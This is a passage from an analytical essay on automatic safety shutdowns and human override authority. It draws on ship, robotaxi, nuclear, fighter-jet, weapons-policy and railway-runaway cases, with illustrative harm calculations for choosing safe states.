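| 01:25:58 | The crew restores the low-voltage supply, and two steering pumps become available |
| Soon after 01:27:02 | Low fuel pressure to the generators leads to a second blackout |
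| 01:29:09 | The ship hits the bridge |

The NTSB found that without the trip, the engine would have kept turning at about slow ahead until it ran out of fuel or the second blackout came. The pilots would therefore have had roughly two more minutes of propulsion, with steering only during about the second minute.

The NTSB concluded that the setting "endangered the vessel" by making it less manoeuvrable, and that losing propulsion so close to the bridge made the crew's other efforts ineffective. The trip took away a chance of avoiding the bridge, but the NTSB did not conclude that the ship would have missed it with the engine running, and the evidence does not show how likely that was.

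The crew could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button on the bridge within six seconds of the alarm. The NTSB called this unrealistic, given the blackout and the many other alarms. According to the ship's builder, the button was meant for momentary false alarms and sensor errors.

The original reason for the shutdown also no longer applied. The ship's first owner wanted it to meet the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships). A later owner chose a different society, whose rules did not require the shutdown. The builder made the shutdown cancellable instead of removing it. The engine's designer told investigators that it had never "specified or encouraged" such a setting.

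The NTSB recommended that the ship's operator, Synergy, make sure no engine of this model on its ships shuts down automatically when cooling-water pressure is low. It also asked the builder to warn other owners, and asked the US Coast Guard to study how large single-engine ships could keep propulsion and steering in restricted waters.

### The maritime rule and its gap

Maritime regulators have long treated propulsion differently from other machinery. The Government of Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* requires a boiler or other machinery to shut down automatically when a serious malfunction presents an immediate danger, but allows automatic shutdown of propulsion only in cases that could lead to "serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion".

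If a ship has an override for that shutdown, its design must prevent accidental use, and a visible signal must show when the override is on. Otherwise, the crew could switch it on by accident or forget to switch it off, leaving the engine unprotected for the rest of the voyage.

This rule would probably have permitted every trip described here, because oil mist can explode, an engine without oil can break down completely, and one without cooling water will eventually suffer serious damage. Its three conditions concern what the fault might do, mainly to the machinery, and don't consider whether the ship is in mid-ocean or 200 feet from a bridge pier.

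The ship's position can affect the outcome only through an override, and the Canadian rule does not require ships to have one. The Damgracht's detector had no override, the Nenita's pilot did not know about the ship's, and the Dali's crew had six seconds to use theirs. An override protects people only if someone who understands the ship's situation knows about it and has time to use it.

### An override with nobody aboard

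On a crewless ship, either a remote operator would have to use the override or the software would have to decide on its own. The operator needs a working link, a clear picture of the surroundings and much more than six seconds. A blackout may disable the link as well as the cooling pump, so designers cannot rely on a remote operator for the fastest trips.

Alternatively, before the ship enters a channel, the remote operator could switch it to a mode in which fewer faults stop the engine, then switch it back in open water. Making the choice in advance gives the operator time to think, but this mode is still an override and needs the same guard and visible signal.

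Removing the crew also means that a trip no longer protects lives on board. An explosion on the Damgracht could have killed the chief engineer, but on an empty ship it would mainly destroy the engine, and nobody would be there to fight any fire that followed. This strengthens the case for keeping the engine running until the ship is clear of another ship with people aboard.

An engine shutdown is also more serious when no crew is aboard. The Damgracht's engine restarted within minutes because somebody could wipe the detector, and the Viking Sky's engineers were there to add oil. On a crewless ship, an engine that trips stays off unless the equipment can diagnose the fault and restart the engine, or somebody can board.

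A second engine would make the choice easier, since one could trip while the other kept the ship under control. The engines would need separate fuel, cooling and electrical supplies, but separate supplies would not be enough if both engines could run short of oil in the same storm.

### Minimal risk condition

Designers of driverless cars use the term *minimal risk condition* for the safe state. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may reach it by stopping in its lane or by moving out of traffic before it stops.

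"Minimal" means only that the risk is lower than it would be if the car drove on, so a car that stops in a tunnel may still be in considerable danger. The definition also refers only to the risk of a crash, which leaves out other harms a stopped car can cause, such as blocking an ambulance. Two incidents in San Francisco show how much the danger depends on where and when a car stops.

### Cruise, October 2023

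On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is usually sensible because it takes the car out of traffic. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

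Cruise had programmed its car with two safe states, stopping in place and pulling over, and the car selected the wrong one. Selecting the right one depended on recognising the type of collision, so premise 4 could hold only if premise 3 held for the collision as well as for the original danger.

Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision carries 1 unit of expected harm, because another car may hit the stopped one. Pulling over carries 0.2 if nobody is under the car and 500 if somebody is. If *q* is the probability that somebody is there, pulling over is better only when:

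*0.2(1 − q) + 500q < 1*

This is true only if *q* is below about 0.0016, or 1 in 625. (The units are again arbitrary.) With these figures, the car should stay still unless the probability that nobody is underneath is more than 99.8 per cent. Failing to detect a person is poor evidence that nobody is there, because many of the car's sensors have little or no view of the space beneath it.

After California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide and, in November 2023, recalled 950 cars. It changed the software so that the cars would stay still after some collisions where they would previously have pulled over. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage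 raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the accident eventually led the company to cease operations.

### Waymo, December 2025

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still. The opposite happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

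Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. According to Cyprus Mail, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the replies and added to the congestion.

Asking for confirmation works well when a few cars do it at different times, but a power cut prompts many cars to ask at once. As an illustration, if remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and an outage raises the number they receive from 20 a minute to 90, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one must wait where it is for ten minutes before its request reaches the front.

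Each stopped car may have been safe from a crash, but other people were worse off. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text that the city's mayor sent Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 that evening, saying that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about six. The chief executive told him at 8:24 that the locations he had reported had been clear since before seven.

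The stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff might have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is hard if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately. Fifty cars waiting at junctions can close a district, even though one is only a nuisance, so designers have to judge a safe state by what happens when the whole fleet enters it.

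Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes an update that tells the cars about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

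Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but each request Waymo removes also eliminates a human check. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told reporters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. This alternative would preserve the human check, but the company would have to pay for staff who are idle on most days.

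Waymo's cars have also failed to stop when they should have. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The article does not link those incidents to the power-cut update, but a car that stops less readily may also drive into places where it should have stopped.

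A stopped car does not always stay harmless. During the Fourth of July gridlock in 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic for hours (Trock 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Their stopped condition was stable only until the batteries ran down. That November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

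### Choosing among several safe states

If no single state is safe everywhere, the designer has to give the system a way to choose. One method has four steps:

1. List the states that the machine can still reach with whatever the fault has left working.
2. Remove any that it cannot hold until help arrives.
3. Estimate the harm in each remaining state for the present situation, and choose the lowest.
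4. Decide in advance what the system should do if it cannot tell what the situation is.

For a car waiting for a remote reply, the third step depends mostly on time:

*total harm = harm in reaching the state + (harm per minute there × minutes until help)*

Suppose that stopping at a junction carries no initial risk but adds 2 units of risk a minute, while pulling over carries 5 units at the start and adds 0.1 a minute. If the reply takes one minute, the total risk is 2 units for waiting at the junction and 5.1 for pulling over. If it takes ten minutes, the totals are 20 and 6. The car should therefore pull over whenever the expected wait is longer than about 2.6 minutes, but it can estimate the wait only if the remote centre sends it the length of the queue.

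For a ship, location matters more. In the next example, stopping the engine does it no harm. Slowing an overheating engine does 15 units of harm, and running it normally does 40. With oil mist, which may explode, the figures are 60 and 150. Stopping also adds 100 units of collision and grounding risk in a channel but only 2 at sea, and slowing adds 30 in a channel and 1 at sea.

| Fault and place | Stop | Slow down | Keep running | Best choice |
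|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating, at sea | 2 | 16 | 40 | Stop |
| Overheating, in a channel | 100 | 45 | 40 | Keep running |
| Oil mist, at sea | 2 | 61 | 150 | Stop |
| Oil mist, in a channel | 100 | 90 | 150 | Slow down |

Each of the three responses is best in some situation, so a rule that always or never stops the engine will sometimes be wrong. But in the channel the differences between the responses are small, and a modest error in the estimates could reverse the choice. The designer should also count harm to people separately from damage to property, since a single total could hide a decision to risk a sailor's life to save an engine.

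The fourth step may favour a response that is rarely the best one. If an overheating ship has lost its position and the chance that it is in a channel is *c*, the expected harm is *2 + 98c* for stopping, *16 + 29c* for slowing down and 40 for running on. Slowing down is the best choice when *c* is between about 20 and 83 per cent, but it is never the best for this fault when the ship's position is known.

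Selecting the response by location makes the system more complicated. A boiler limiter needs only a water level reading, but a ship's system that selects its response this way also needs the ship's position, the depth of water and the traffic nearby. The blackout that stops the ship's cooling pump may also disable the instruments that supply this information. Engineers also have more to test. Ten faults with one response give them ten cases to check, but with four kinds of location and three responses the number rises to 120, before they consider two faults at once or a ship that enters a channel while it is already slowing down.

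It is sensible for a safety system to distinguish only as many situations as the evidence supports. On a ship, distinguishing "in a channel" from "at sea" may provide most of the benefit. A car could start with a rule that it never moves after a collision until something has confirmed that nobody is underneath. Some automatic shutdowns need no new logic because they can be removed. The Dali's owner could have removed the low-cooling-pressure shutdown, since neither the ship's current rules nor the engine's designer required it.

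## Who holds authority when nobody is there to decide

The people who set the Dali's engine to stop on low cooling-water pressure decided years ahead what it would do in Baltimore harbour, although none of them can have had that night in mind. Premise 5 requires accountable people to have authorised a protective action beforehand and to be able to review it. The usual defence of automatic trips, that automation moves the human decision earlier rather than removing it, rests on this premise.

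An engineer who sets a boiler's trip level in advance has weeks to decide, can consult colleagues, and is not distracted by alarms. But he doesn't know the circumstances in which a trip will happen, and his choice applies to every boiler of that design. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a US recall of a driving system that had been programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The programming made an illegal manoeuvre the policy for a whole fleet, rather than a single violation by one driver.

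Premise 5 therefore requires that it be clear who made the decision and that somebody else has checked it. The IAEA's international design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1), gives the prime responsibility for safety to the organisation that runs the plant. Responsibility for the design passes from the vendor to the applicant when the applicant applies for authorisation. People other than the original designers must verify the design before the plant operates.

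The operating organisation must also designate a body to be responsible for the design throughout the plant's life and to approve any changes. This matters because an automatic shutdown can stay authorised after the reason for it has gone, as one did on the Dali. A body with a standing duty to check the purpose of each trip might have removed that shutdown.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Nobody can list in advance everything that might happen, so a machine may carry out an action in a different situation from the one for which an engineer authorised it. For example, a Cruise car pulled over after a collision while a woman was underneath it.

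One reply is to limit the machine's authority to situations that somebody has thought through. This works well for a boiler, where a low-water limiter puts out the flame when the water level falls too far. Its designers did not have to foresee every cause, such as a failed pump or a split pipe, because putting out the flame is right whenever the water is low. A car's designers have a harder job because the right response to a collision depends on the kind of collision.

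Someone or something must also detect when the machine has left the conditions its designers foresaw. Engineers call the conditions a vehicle is designed for its *operational design domain*. Koopman and Widen point out that engineers have often relied on a human operator to stay within such limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Without a driver, the vehicle itself must not start a trip outside its domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response if conditions change suddenly during the trip.

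Limiting the machine's authority makes premise 3 more demanding, because the machine must detect when a situation is beyond its competence as well as when there is danger. It also needs a default action for situations it can't handle, and somebody has to authorise that default. During the San Francisco power cut, the default action of Waymo's cars caused them to block junctions.

An owner who claims that an event was unforeseeable should have to show that someone looked for the risk beforehand. According to Koopman and Widen, the company whose robotaxi dragged the pedestrian tried to portray the accident as an unforeseeable freak event. They call it "highly problematic" to move a car before locating the injured person it has just hit. They also describe an earlier mass stranding of robotaxis, attributed to a concert overloading the phone network, and ask what a power cut after an earthquake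 might do. San Francisco's power cut came the year after they published that question.

### Nobody may switch off the cooling

Nuclear regulators strictly limit a person's ability to stop a protective action once it has started. Under paragraph 6.33 of the IAEA standard, the design must prevent operators from doing anything that could make the protection system less effective, but it must not counteract correct operator actions during an accident. Paragraph 404 of ONR's principles makes the same distinction and also lets staff deal with anything else that threatens safety.

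The rule deliberately allows people to add protection but not to take it away. ONR applies this to commercial motives too, so an owner who wants operators to step in early to save money must show that the operators could not undo the work of a properly functioning system.

The best evidence for the rule is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit opened and stuck, and the reactor began losing water. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing it. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit, and concluded that there was too much water. Their training had warned them against letting that tank fill. Within minutes they shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other, and roughly half the core eventually melted.

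The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on through the early stages. The operators cut the flow while pressure in the reactor was still low, the condition that had started the pumps. A design that met ONR's rule would have prevented them from cutting it.

The staff also ended the leak, more than two hours into the accident, by closing a second valve behind the stuck one, which the automatic system had not done. Paragraph 404 would have allowed the staff to do this. They might have closed the second valve sooner if a light in the control room had not misled them. The light showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. ONR now wants operators to have a clear and direct way to confirm that a safety system has operated correctly, at least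 where the owner relies on operators to support that system.

The rule can protect a mistaken action, because ONR counts a system as responding "correctly" while a protection signal continues to demand its action, and a broken sensor can produce that signal. This is tolerable on a reactor, where pumping in water that the core does not need usually does limited harm. Applied to MCAS, which acted on a single faulty sensor, the same rule would have forbidden the pilots from overriding the system to save the aircraft.

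Even an unattended plant has someone to restrain, because somebody eventually arrives or logs in remotely, having missed the start of the event. ONR justifies its 30-minute rule on the grounds that operators are most likely to make mistakes when an event is new to them. A boiler engineer who walks in at four in the morning, with the factory manager asking for steam, is in much the same position.

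### The captain's last word

Pilots and ships' officers have traditionally held the opposite view, that the person in command must always be able to override the equipment. US aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft's operation. SOLAS, the sea-safety treaty, forbids a ship's owner to stop the master from making any decision he judges necessary for safety of life at sea. These rules were written about people giving orders, but an engine shutdown that nobody can cancel restricts the master as much as an order from the owner would.

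The first argument for this view is that a master can see the bridge ahead, which the engine's pressure switch cannot detect. He is also aboard, so he shares the consequences of his decision, unlike the engineer who chose the switch's setting. The view has spread beyond transport. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stop them.

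Fighter pilots have tested it more severely than most. NLR (2017), the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes what happened when engineers first flew Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a fighter out of a dive. Pilots were "adamant" about having final authority, so the test team let them override it at any time. In steep recoveries, an override lasting only 0.3 seconds cost hundreds of feet of extra height. (A jet diving vertically at 500 knots falls about 250 feet in that time, even before allowing for the delay in resuming the climb.)

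The team concluded that letting pilots fully override the system would leave them less protected. During a recovery, pilots could not control roll or yaw, but they could pull up harder, up to the aircraft's limits. They could still switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

This compromise resembles the nuclear rule in that the pilot can add to the recovery but cannot weaken it with a stray movement. However, it keeps the off switch, which a nuclear regulator would object to. I expect few pilots would use the switch during a real dive, but it protects them if the system malfunctions.

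An override offers protection only if someone can reach it, so an owner cannot justify a dangerous automatic action by citing a cancel button that nobody was there to press.

### When a weapon loses its link

Both views assume that the machine should act if nobody objects. A third view is that a machine should have less authority when its operator is absent. The clearest example comes from weapons, though they are not designed to protect the people they hit.

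In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive required those on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves if they lost communications.

The clause did not require the weapon to stop. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that could pursue an already selected target even after losing its data link. In doing so, it would carry out the operator's last decision without making any new ones.

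That clause is missing from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text. Its rule is more general. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator, and with the link down it can only end the engagement. But losing the link does not by itself require the weapon to stop, so a fully autonomous weapon that was still within its limits could go on selecting targets.

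The directive relies instead on advance authorisation. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review, which is one way to limit authority to the conditions officials foresaw. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, when officials probably have the least time to consider what they have not foreseen.

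Some defensive weapons do not need these reviews, including supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed ships and bases, provided that they select only objects, not people, as targets. This exemption closely follows premise 1, since a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a response. The 2023 text also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The case for this exemption is weaker, because waiting for approval would usually mean losing equipment rather than lives.

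There is a serious military argument against reducing a weapon's authority when its link fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be useful because they could operate where communications are poor or blocked by an enemy. If every weapon held its fire on losing contact, an enemy could disarm it with a jammer. But this vulnerability is not evidence that a weapon can tell a soldier from a farmer without help, and jamming does not make it any better at doing so.

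The policy may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons to them. Otherwise, officials might review a drone but not the software that made the decision to strike, because nobody had classified that software as a weapon.

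### What divides the three views

Each of the three views suits a different kind of action, so they conflict less than they seem to. Which view fits depends largely on whether people can undo the action, who suffers if it is wrong, and what happens if the machine does nothing.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Who suffers if it is wrong? | What if nothing acts? | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
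| Putting out a boiler's flame | Yes | Mainly the owner | The boiler may explode | No restart until somebody has checked |
| Starting a reactor's emergency cooling | Mostly | Mainly the owner | The core may melt | No cancelling while the signal lasts |
| Stopping a ship's engine in a channel | Perhaps not in time | The crew and people nearby | The engine may be wrecked or explode | An informed officer may override |
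| Intercepting a missile aimed at a crewed ship | No | Anyone in a misidentified aircraft | The crew may die | Act at once, with a supervisor able to stop it |
| Selecting a new target after losing the link | No | People at the target | The target may escape | Hold fire |

The choice between the nuclear rule and the captain's can be put as a calculation. Keep *H* for the harm that a correct action averts and *F* for the cost of a false one, and let *r* be the share of activations that are false. If an operator cancels a false activation with probability *a* and a real one with probability *b*, an override does more good than harm when:

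*r × a × F > (1 − r) × b × H*

Suppose that 95 per cent of a reactor's emergency-cooling activations are false, and that a false activation does 1 unit of harm (*F*) while cancelling a real one does 1,000 (*H*). If the crew cancels 90 per cent of the false activations and 5 per cent of the real ones, the override prevents an average of about 0.86 units of harm per activation and causes 2.5. Even a crew this accurate should not have the override. It would be worthwhile only if the crew cancelled fewer than about one in 58 real activations.

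Suppose, for illustration, that a safety system on a ship in a channel causes 80 units of harm when it activates falsely (*F*) and prevents 100 when it activates correctly (*H*), and that half its activations are false. If the officers cancel half of the false activations (*a*) and 5 per cent of the real ones (*b*), the override prevents an average of 20 units of harm per activation and allows 2.5, so they should have it. When nobody is there, *a* and *b* are both zero and the override makes no difference, so the designers must decide in advance whether the system acts at all.

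The calculation adds up harm regardless of who bears it, which is a weakness. A fighter pilot accepts some risk from Auto GCAS in return for its protection, but a pedestrian bears risk from a robotaxi without any such exchange. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department complained about happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. They also note that it is among the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration. Even so, people there bore risks from a stopping rule they had no part in choosing. When the harm falls on outsiders, a company's approval carries little authority, and a regulator should also have to approve the rule.

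### Who answers afterwards

When a machine acts wrongly, investigators and courts tend to blame the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where public accounts blamed operator error although a misleading indicator light and the operators' training had done much to cause the mistake.

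The Tempe crash fits her description in part. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had delayed the brakes and removed the second operator. Arizona prosecutors charged the Uber operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and three years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. But the operator was watching a television show when her job was to watch the road, so she was partly to blame, even if she carried more of the blame than she should have.

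With nobody in the driver's seat, there is no operator to blame, and designers lose a safeguard they may have counted on. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates each hazard partly by its *controllability*, which is broadly how likely the driver or somebody else is to avoid the harm. A hazard that an alert driver could easily control needs less protection from the equipment. If the manufacturer removes the driver but keeps the old rating, the design still relies on a driver to control the hazard.

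In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official is plainly right about the software, since it cannot stand trial or pay compensation. But holding the operator responsible is fair only if he could have understood and stopped what the weapon did. If he could not, responsibility should pass up the chain of command to whoever approved the weapon's use in those conditions.

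Identifying who held authority over an automated action requires records. The IAEA standard calls for instruments that record the course of an accident for later analysis. These are especially important for an unattended machine because there may be no witness. A useful record would include the sensor readings, the rule the machine applied, the software version it was running and who had approved that version.

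Remote staff could easily become the next crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Suppose a remote worker has a few seconds to confirm that a robotaxi may cross a dark junction, with a narrow camera view and dozens of other requests waiting. If she says yes and the car hits somebody, the log will show that a human approved the crossing. But the company decided how many requests she would handle and how little she would see, and it should not be able to shift responsibility for those decisions to her by requiring her approval.

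## Faults in timers, resets and modes, and the safeguards against them

A machine that runs unattended needs logic that an attended one does not. This logic must hold a brake on until a person arrives, keep a burner from relighting while the fault that put it out remains, and check whether a room is empty before gas fills it. It can fail, sometimes long after the original danger seems to be over. In two railway accidents, the brakes on a stationary train released while nobody was in the cab.

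### A brake with a one-hour timer

At about 3:40 am on 5 November 2018, a train carrying iron ore for the mining company BHP stopped automatically on a slope in Western Australia. It had four locomotives and 268 ore cars, and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) traces the stop to a cable connector that separated near the front of the train.

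A conventional train brakes through an air pipe that runs its whole length. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, the drop in pressure makes each car apply its own brakes. BHP had added an electronic system to this one. A cable carried power and braking commands to a control unit on each car, which worked the brakes while the pipe stayed full of air. The protection initially worked when the cable parted, as the units behind the break lost contact with the lead locomotive and made an emergency stop.

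Train control told the driver to secure the cars with mechanical handbrakes. The driver should also have moved the brake handle to its emergency position before leaving the cab. That would have emptied the brake pipe and applied the conventional air brakes on every car. The driver missed this step, so most of the cars depended on their battery-powered control units.

BHP's system followed the American standard S-4200, under which a timer shuts down each of those units one hour after it has lost both the cable's power and the lead locomotive's signal, to save its battery. As the unit shuts down, it releases its electronic brake, leaving only the air brake to hold the car. The air brake was off because the pipe was still full, so at 4:38, sixty minutes after the cable parted, the brakes released on most of the train. The driver, still on the ground applying handbrakes, heard air escaping and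 noticed the train lurch forward.

The train ran for about 91 km with nobody aboard and reached 162 km/h. Controllers derailed it by switching it between tracks at speed. The crash destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and about 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

The batteries were probably far from flat, since the units in BHP's earlier trials ran on battery power for about 11 hours before they started to cut out. The timer makes sense for a car parked in a yard, where a working brake unit only drains its battery, but it ran the same way on a car that was helping to hold a loaded train on a 1.5 per cent slope.

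One person could not have secured the train within the hour. When the brakes released, the driver had been working for about 45 minutes and had 20 to 30 cars left in the front half of the train. The driver had therefore applied roughly 110 handbrakes, or one every 25 seconds. The controller had calculated that effectively every car needed its handbrake applied, and at that pace all 268 would have taken about 1 hour 50 minutes. A maintenance gang arrived at 4:22 to help, but began by mistake on an empty train on the next track.

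A longer timer would have helped that night, but a job can outlast any fixed time. A brake that holds until something else has taken over is safer. For example, the system could empty the air pipe before its units shut down, so that the conventional brakes would already be on.

According to iTeh Standards, the European boiler standard, EN 12953-6, lets a technician who is testing a boiler bypass both channels of the low-water limiter for up to 30 seconds, or one channel for up to five minutes. If the time runs out, even because the technician has walked off, the boiler loses its energy supply and locks out. This is a safer outcome than in the BHP case, where the brakes were going to release after the driver left.

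BHP had learned about its timer 19 months before the accident. In March 2017, another loaded train had a similar fault a few kilometres away, and its driver left the cab with the air pipe full. That train did not run away. BHP's maintenance staff investigated the next day, and the brake supplier confirmed the 60-minute shutdown. BHP then changed its instructions to require drivers to empty the pipe. But it did not add this kind of fault to its risk assessment for uncontrolled train movements, so its routine checks on critical safeguards never covered the new instruction.

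The ATSB concluded that the system was still vulnerable because a driver who forgot one action could cause a runaway. BHP now requires drivers to record their actions on a form and confirm them with train control before leaving the cab.

### Brakes that needed a running engine

The oil train that destroyed much of the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on 6 July 2013 needed a running engine to stay still while parked. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, its engineer had parked it for the night on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from the town. He set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars. He left the locomotives' own air brakes on but released those on the 72 tank cars. He left the lead engine running, and its compressor kept up the air pressure.

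The railway's rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, and the engineer had to test this. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on. The train did not move, so the test seemed to succeed.

Shortly before midnight, the engine caught fire. Firefighters shut it down and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, in line with the railway's instructions. With the compressor stopped, air began to leak at about 1 pound per square inch (psi) a minute.

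The TSB calculated that holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds and the locomotives' air brakes supplied 215,500 at full pressure, which together was well over what was needed. An hour after the engine stopped, the pressure had fallen to 27 psi and the air brakes supplied only 97,400 pounds. The total was then 146,000 pounds, just under what was needed, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph before 63 tank cars derailed in the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

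The tank cars' own brakes might have compensated for the failure. Like the conventional brakes on BHP's train, they come on if a hose bursts and the pipe empties quickly. But each car's valve responds only to a sufficient difference in pressure, and this leak was too slow to produce one. When the TSB let the air leak out of a similar train, no car braked. In a test on one car, the pressure fell from 90 psi to 10 psi over 75 minutes without applying the brakes. The design was fail-safe only against a sudden loss of air, so tests of such equipment need to drain it slowly as well as quickly.

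The lead locomotive also had a vigilance device, which applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding. Cutting power to this kind of device usually empties the brake pipe and applies the brakes on every car. But a previous owner had connected this locomotive's device directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters opened the breakers. The TSB tested eight of the company's locomotives and found that opening the breakers did not apply the brakes on five of them. Canadian rules did not require the device to apply the brakes when it lost power, so inspectors did not have to check whether it did.

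A battery connection keeps a safety device working, but it also removes the protection that would have followed from the device's failure.

A *de-energise to trip* system shuts equipment down when its electric current stops. In a boiler, the current holds the fuel valve open against a spring, so a broken wire or a blown fuse closes the valve just as a real trip would. CLAP's *Guideline H-15* (2016), which interprets EU law on pressure equipment for boilers without continuous supervision, requires safety devices to shut the boiler down safely if their power supply fails. It also requires the boiler to get rid of its remaining heat without human help.

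This arrangement makes false trips more common, because a brief dip in the electricity supply can put out the burner. It also works only where the machine can be safe without power. On a ship like the Dali, where losing electrical power also stopped the engine, designers need a backup supply.

A parked train can be safe without power if something mechanical holds it. TSB's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes. The company's rules required at least nine, and the engineer applied seven. Even full air brakes would have held the train only temporarily. In two earlier runaways that the TSB investigated, the air brakes leaked off after about seven hours in one case and after about one hour on most of the cars in the other.

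Simple devices can stop a train from rolling even if its brakes fail. A portable chock placed against the wheels may weigh only 20 pounds. A portable *derail*, a device on the rail that forces a runaway car off the track, weighs about 40 pounds. At Nantes, a derail on the siding next to the oil train protected the main track from cars rolling out of the siding. The oil train was on the main track, which had no similar device to protect the town.

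In August 2014 the TSB recommended that Canada require railways to add physical defences against runaways. In March 2026 the TSB still rated the response "Satisfactory in Part" and kept the file open.

The TSB's list of possible defences included electronically controlled brakes, the type BHP was then fitting to its ore trains. These brakes apply automatically if the pipe pressure falls below 50 psi, which happened at Nantes about 17 minutes before the train moved. However, with the locomotives' power off, control units built to the American standard would have shut down after an hour, about when the train began to roll. The brakes might therefore only have delayed the accident.

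### Restarting into the same fault

Suppose a worn feed pump can supply a boiler at half load but not at full load. At full load, the water level falls and the limiter shuts off the burner. The pump then catches up, and the level returns to normal within a few minutes. If the controls relight the burner, the level falls again, and the cycle may repeat until morning, heating and cooling the metal each time. The level reading is accurate throughout, but a normal reading does not show that the pump can keep up at full load.

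A second trip soon after the first is strong evidence of a lasting fault. Suppose that one first trip in five has a lasting cause, such as the pump, and that the rest have passing causes, such as a surge in demand for steam. A lasting cause always trips the boiler again within an hour, and a passing one does so 2 per cent of the time. After a second trip, the probability of a lasting cause is:

*0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 93 per cent*

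(These figures are illustrative.) One automatic restart may therefore be reasonable after a mild event, as at the "first low" level on older boilers. But the controls should count restarts and lock the machine out when the count reaches a limit.

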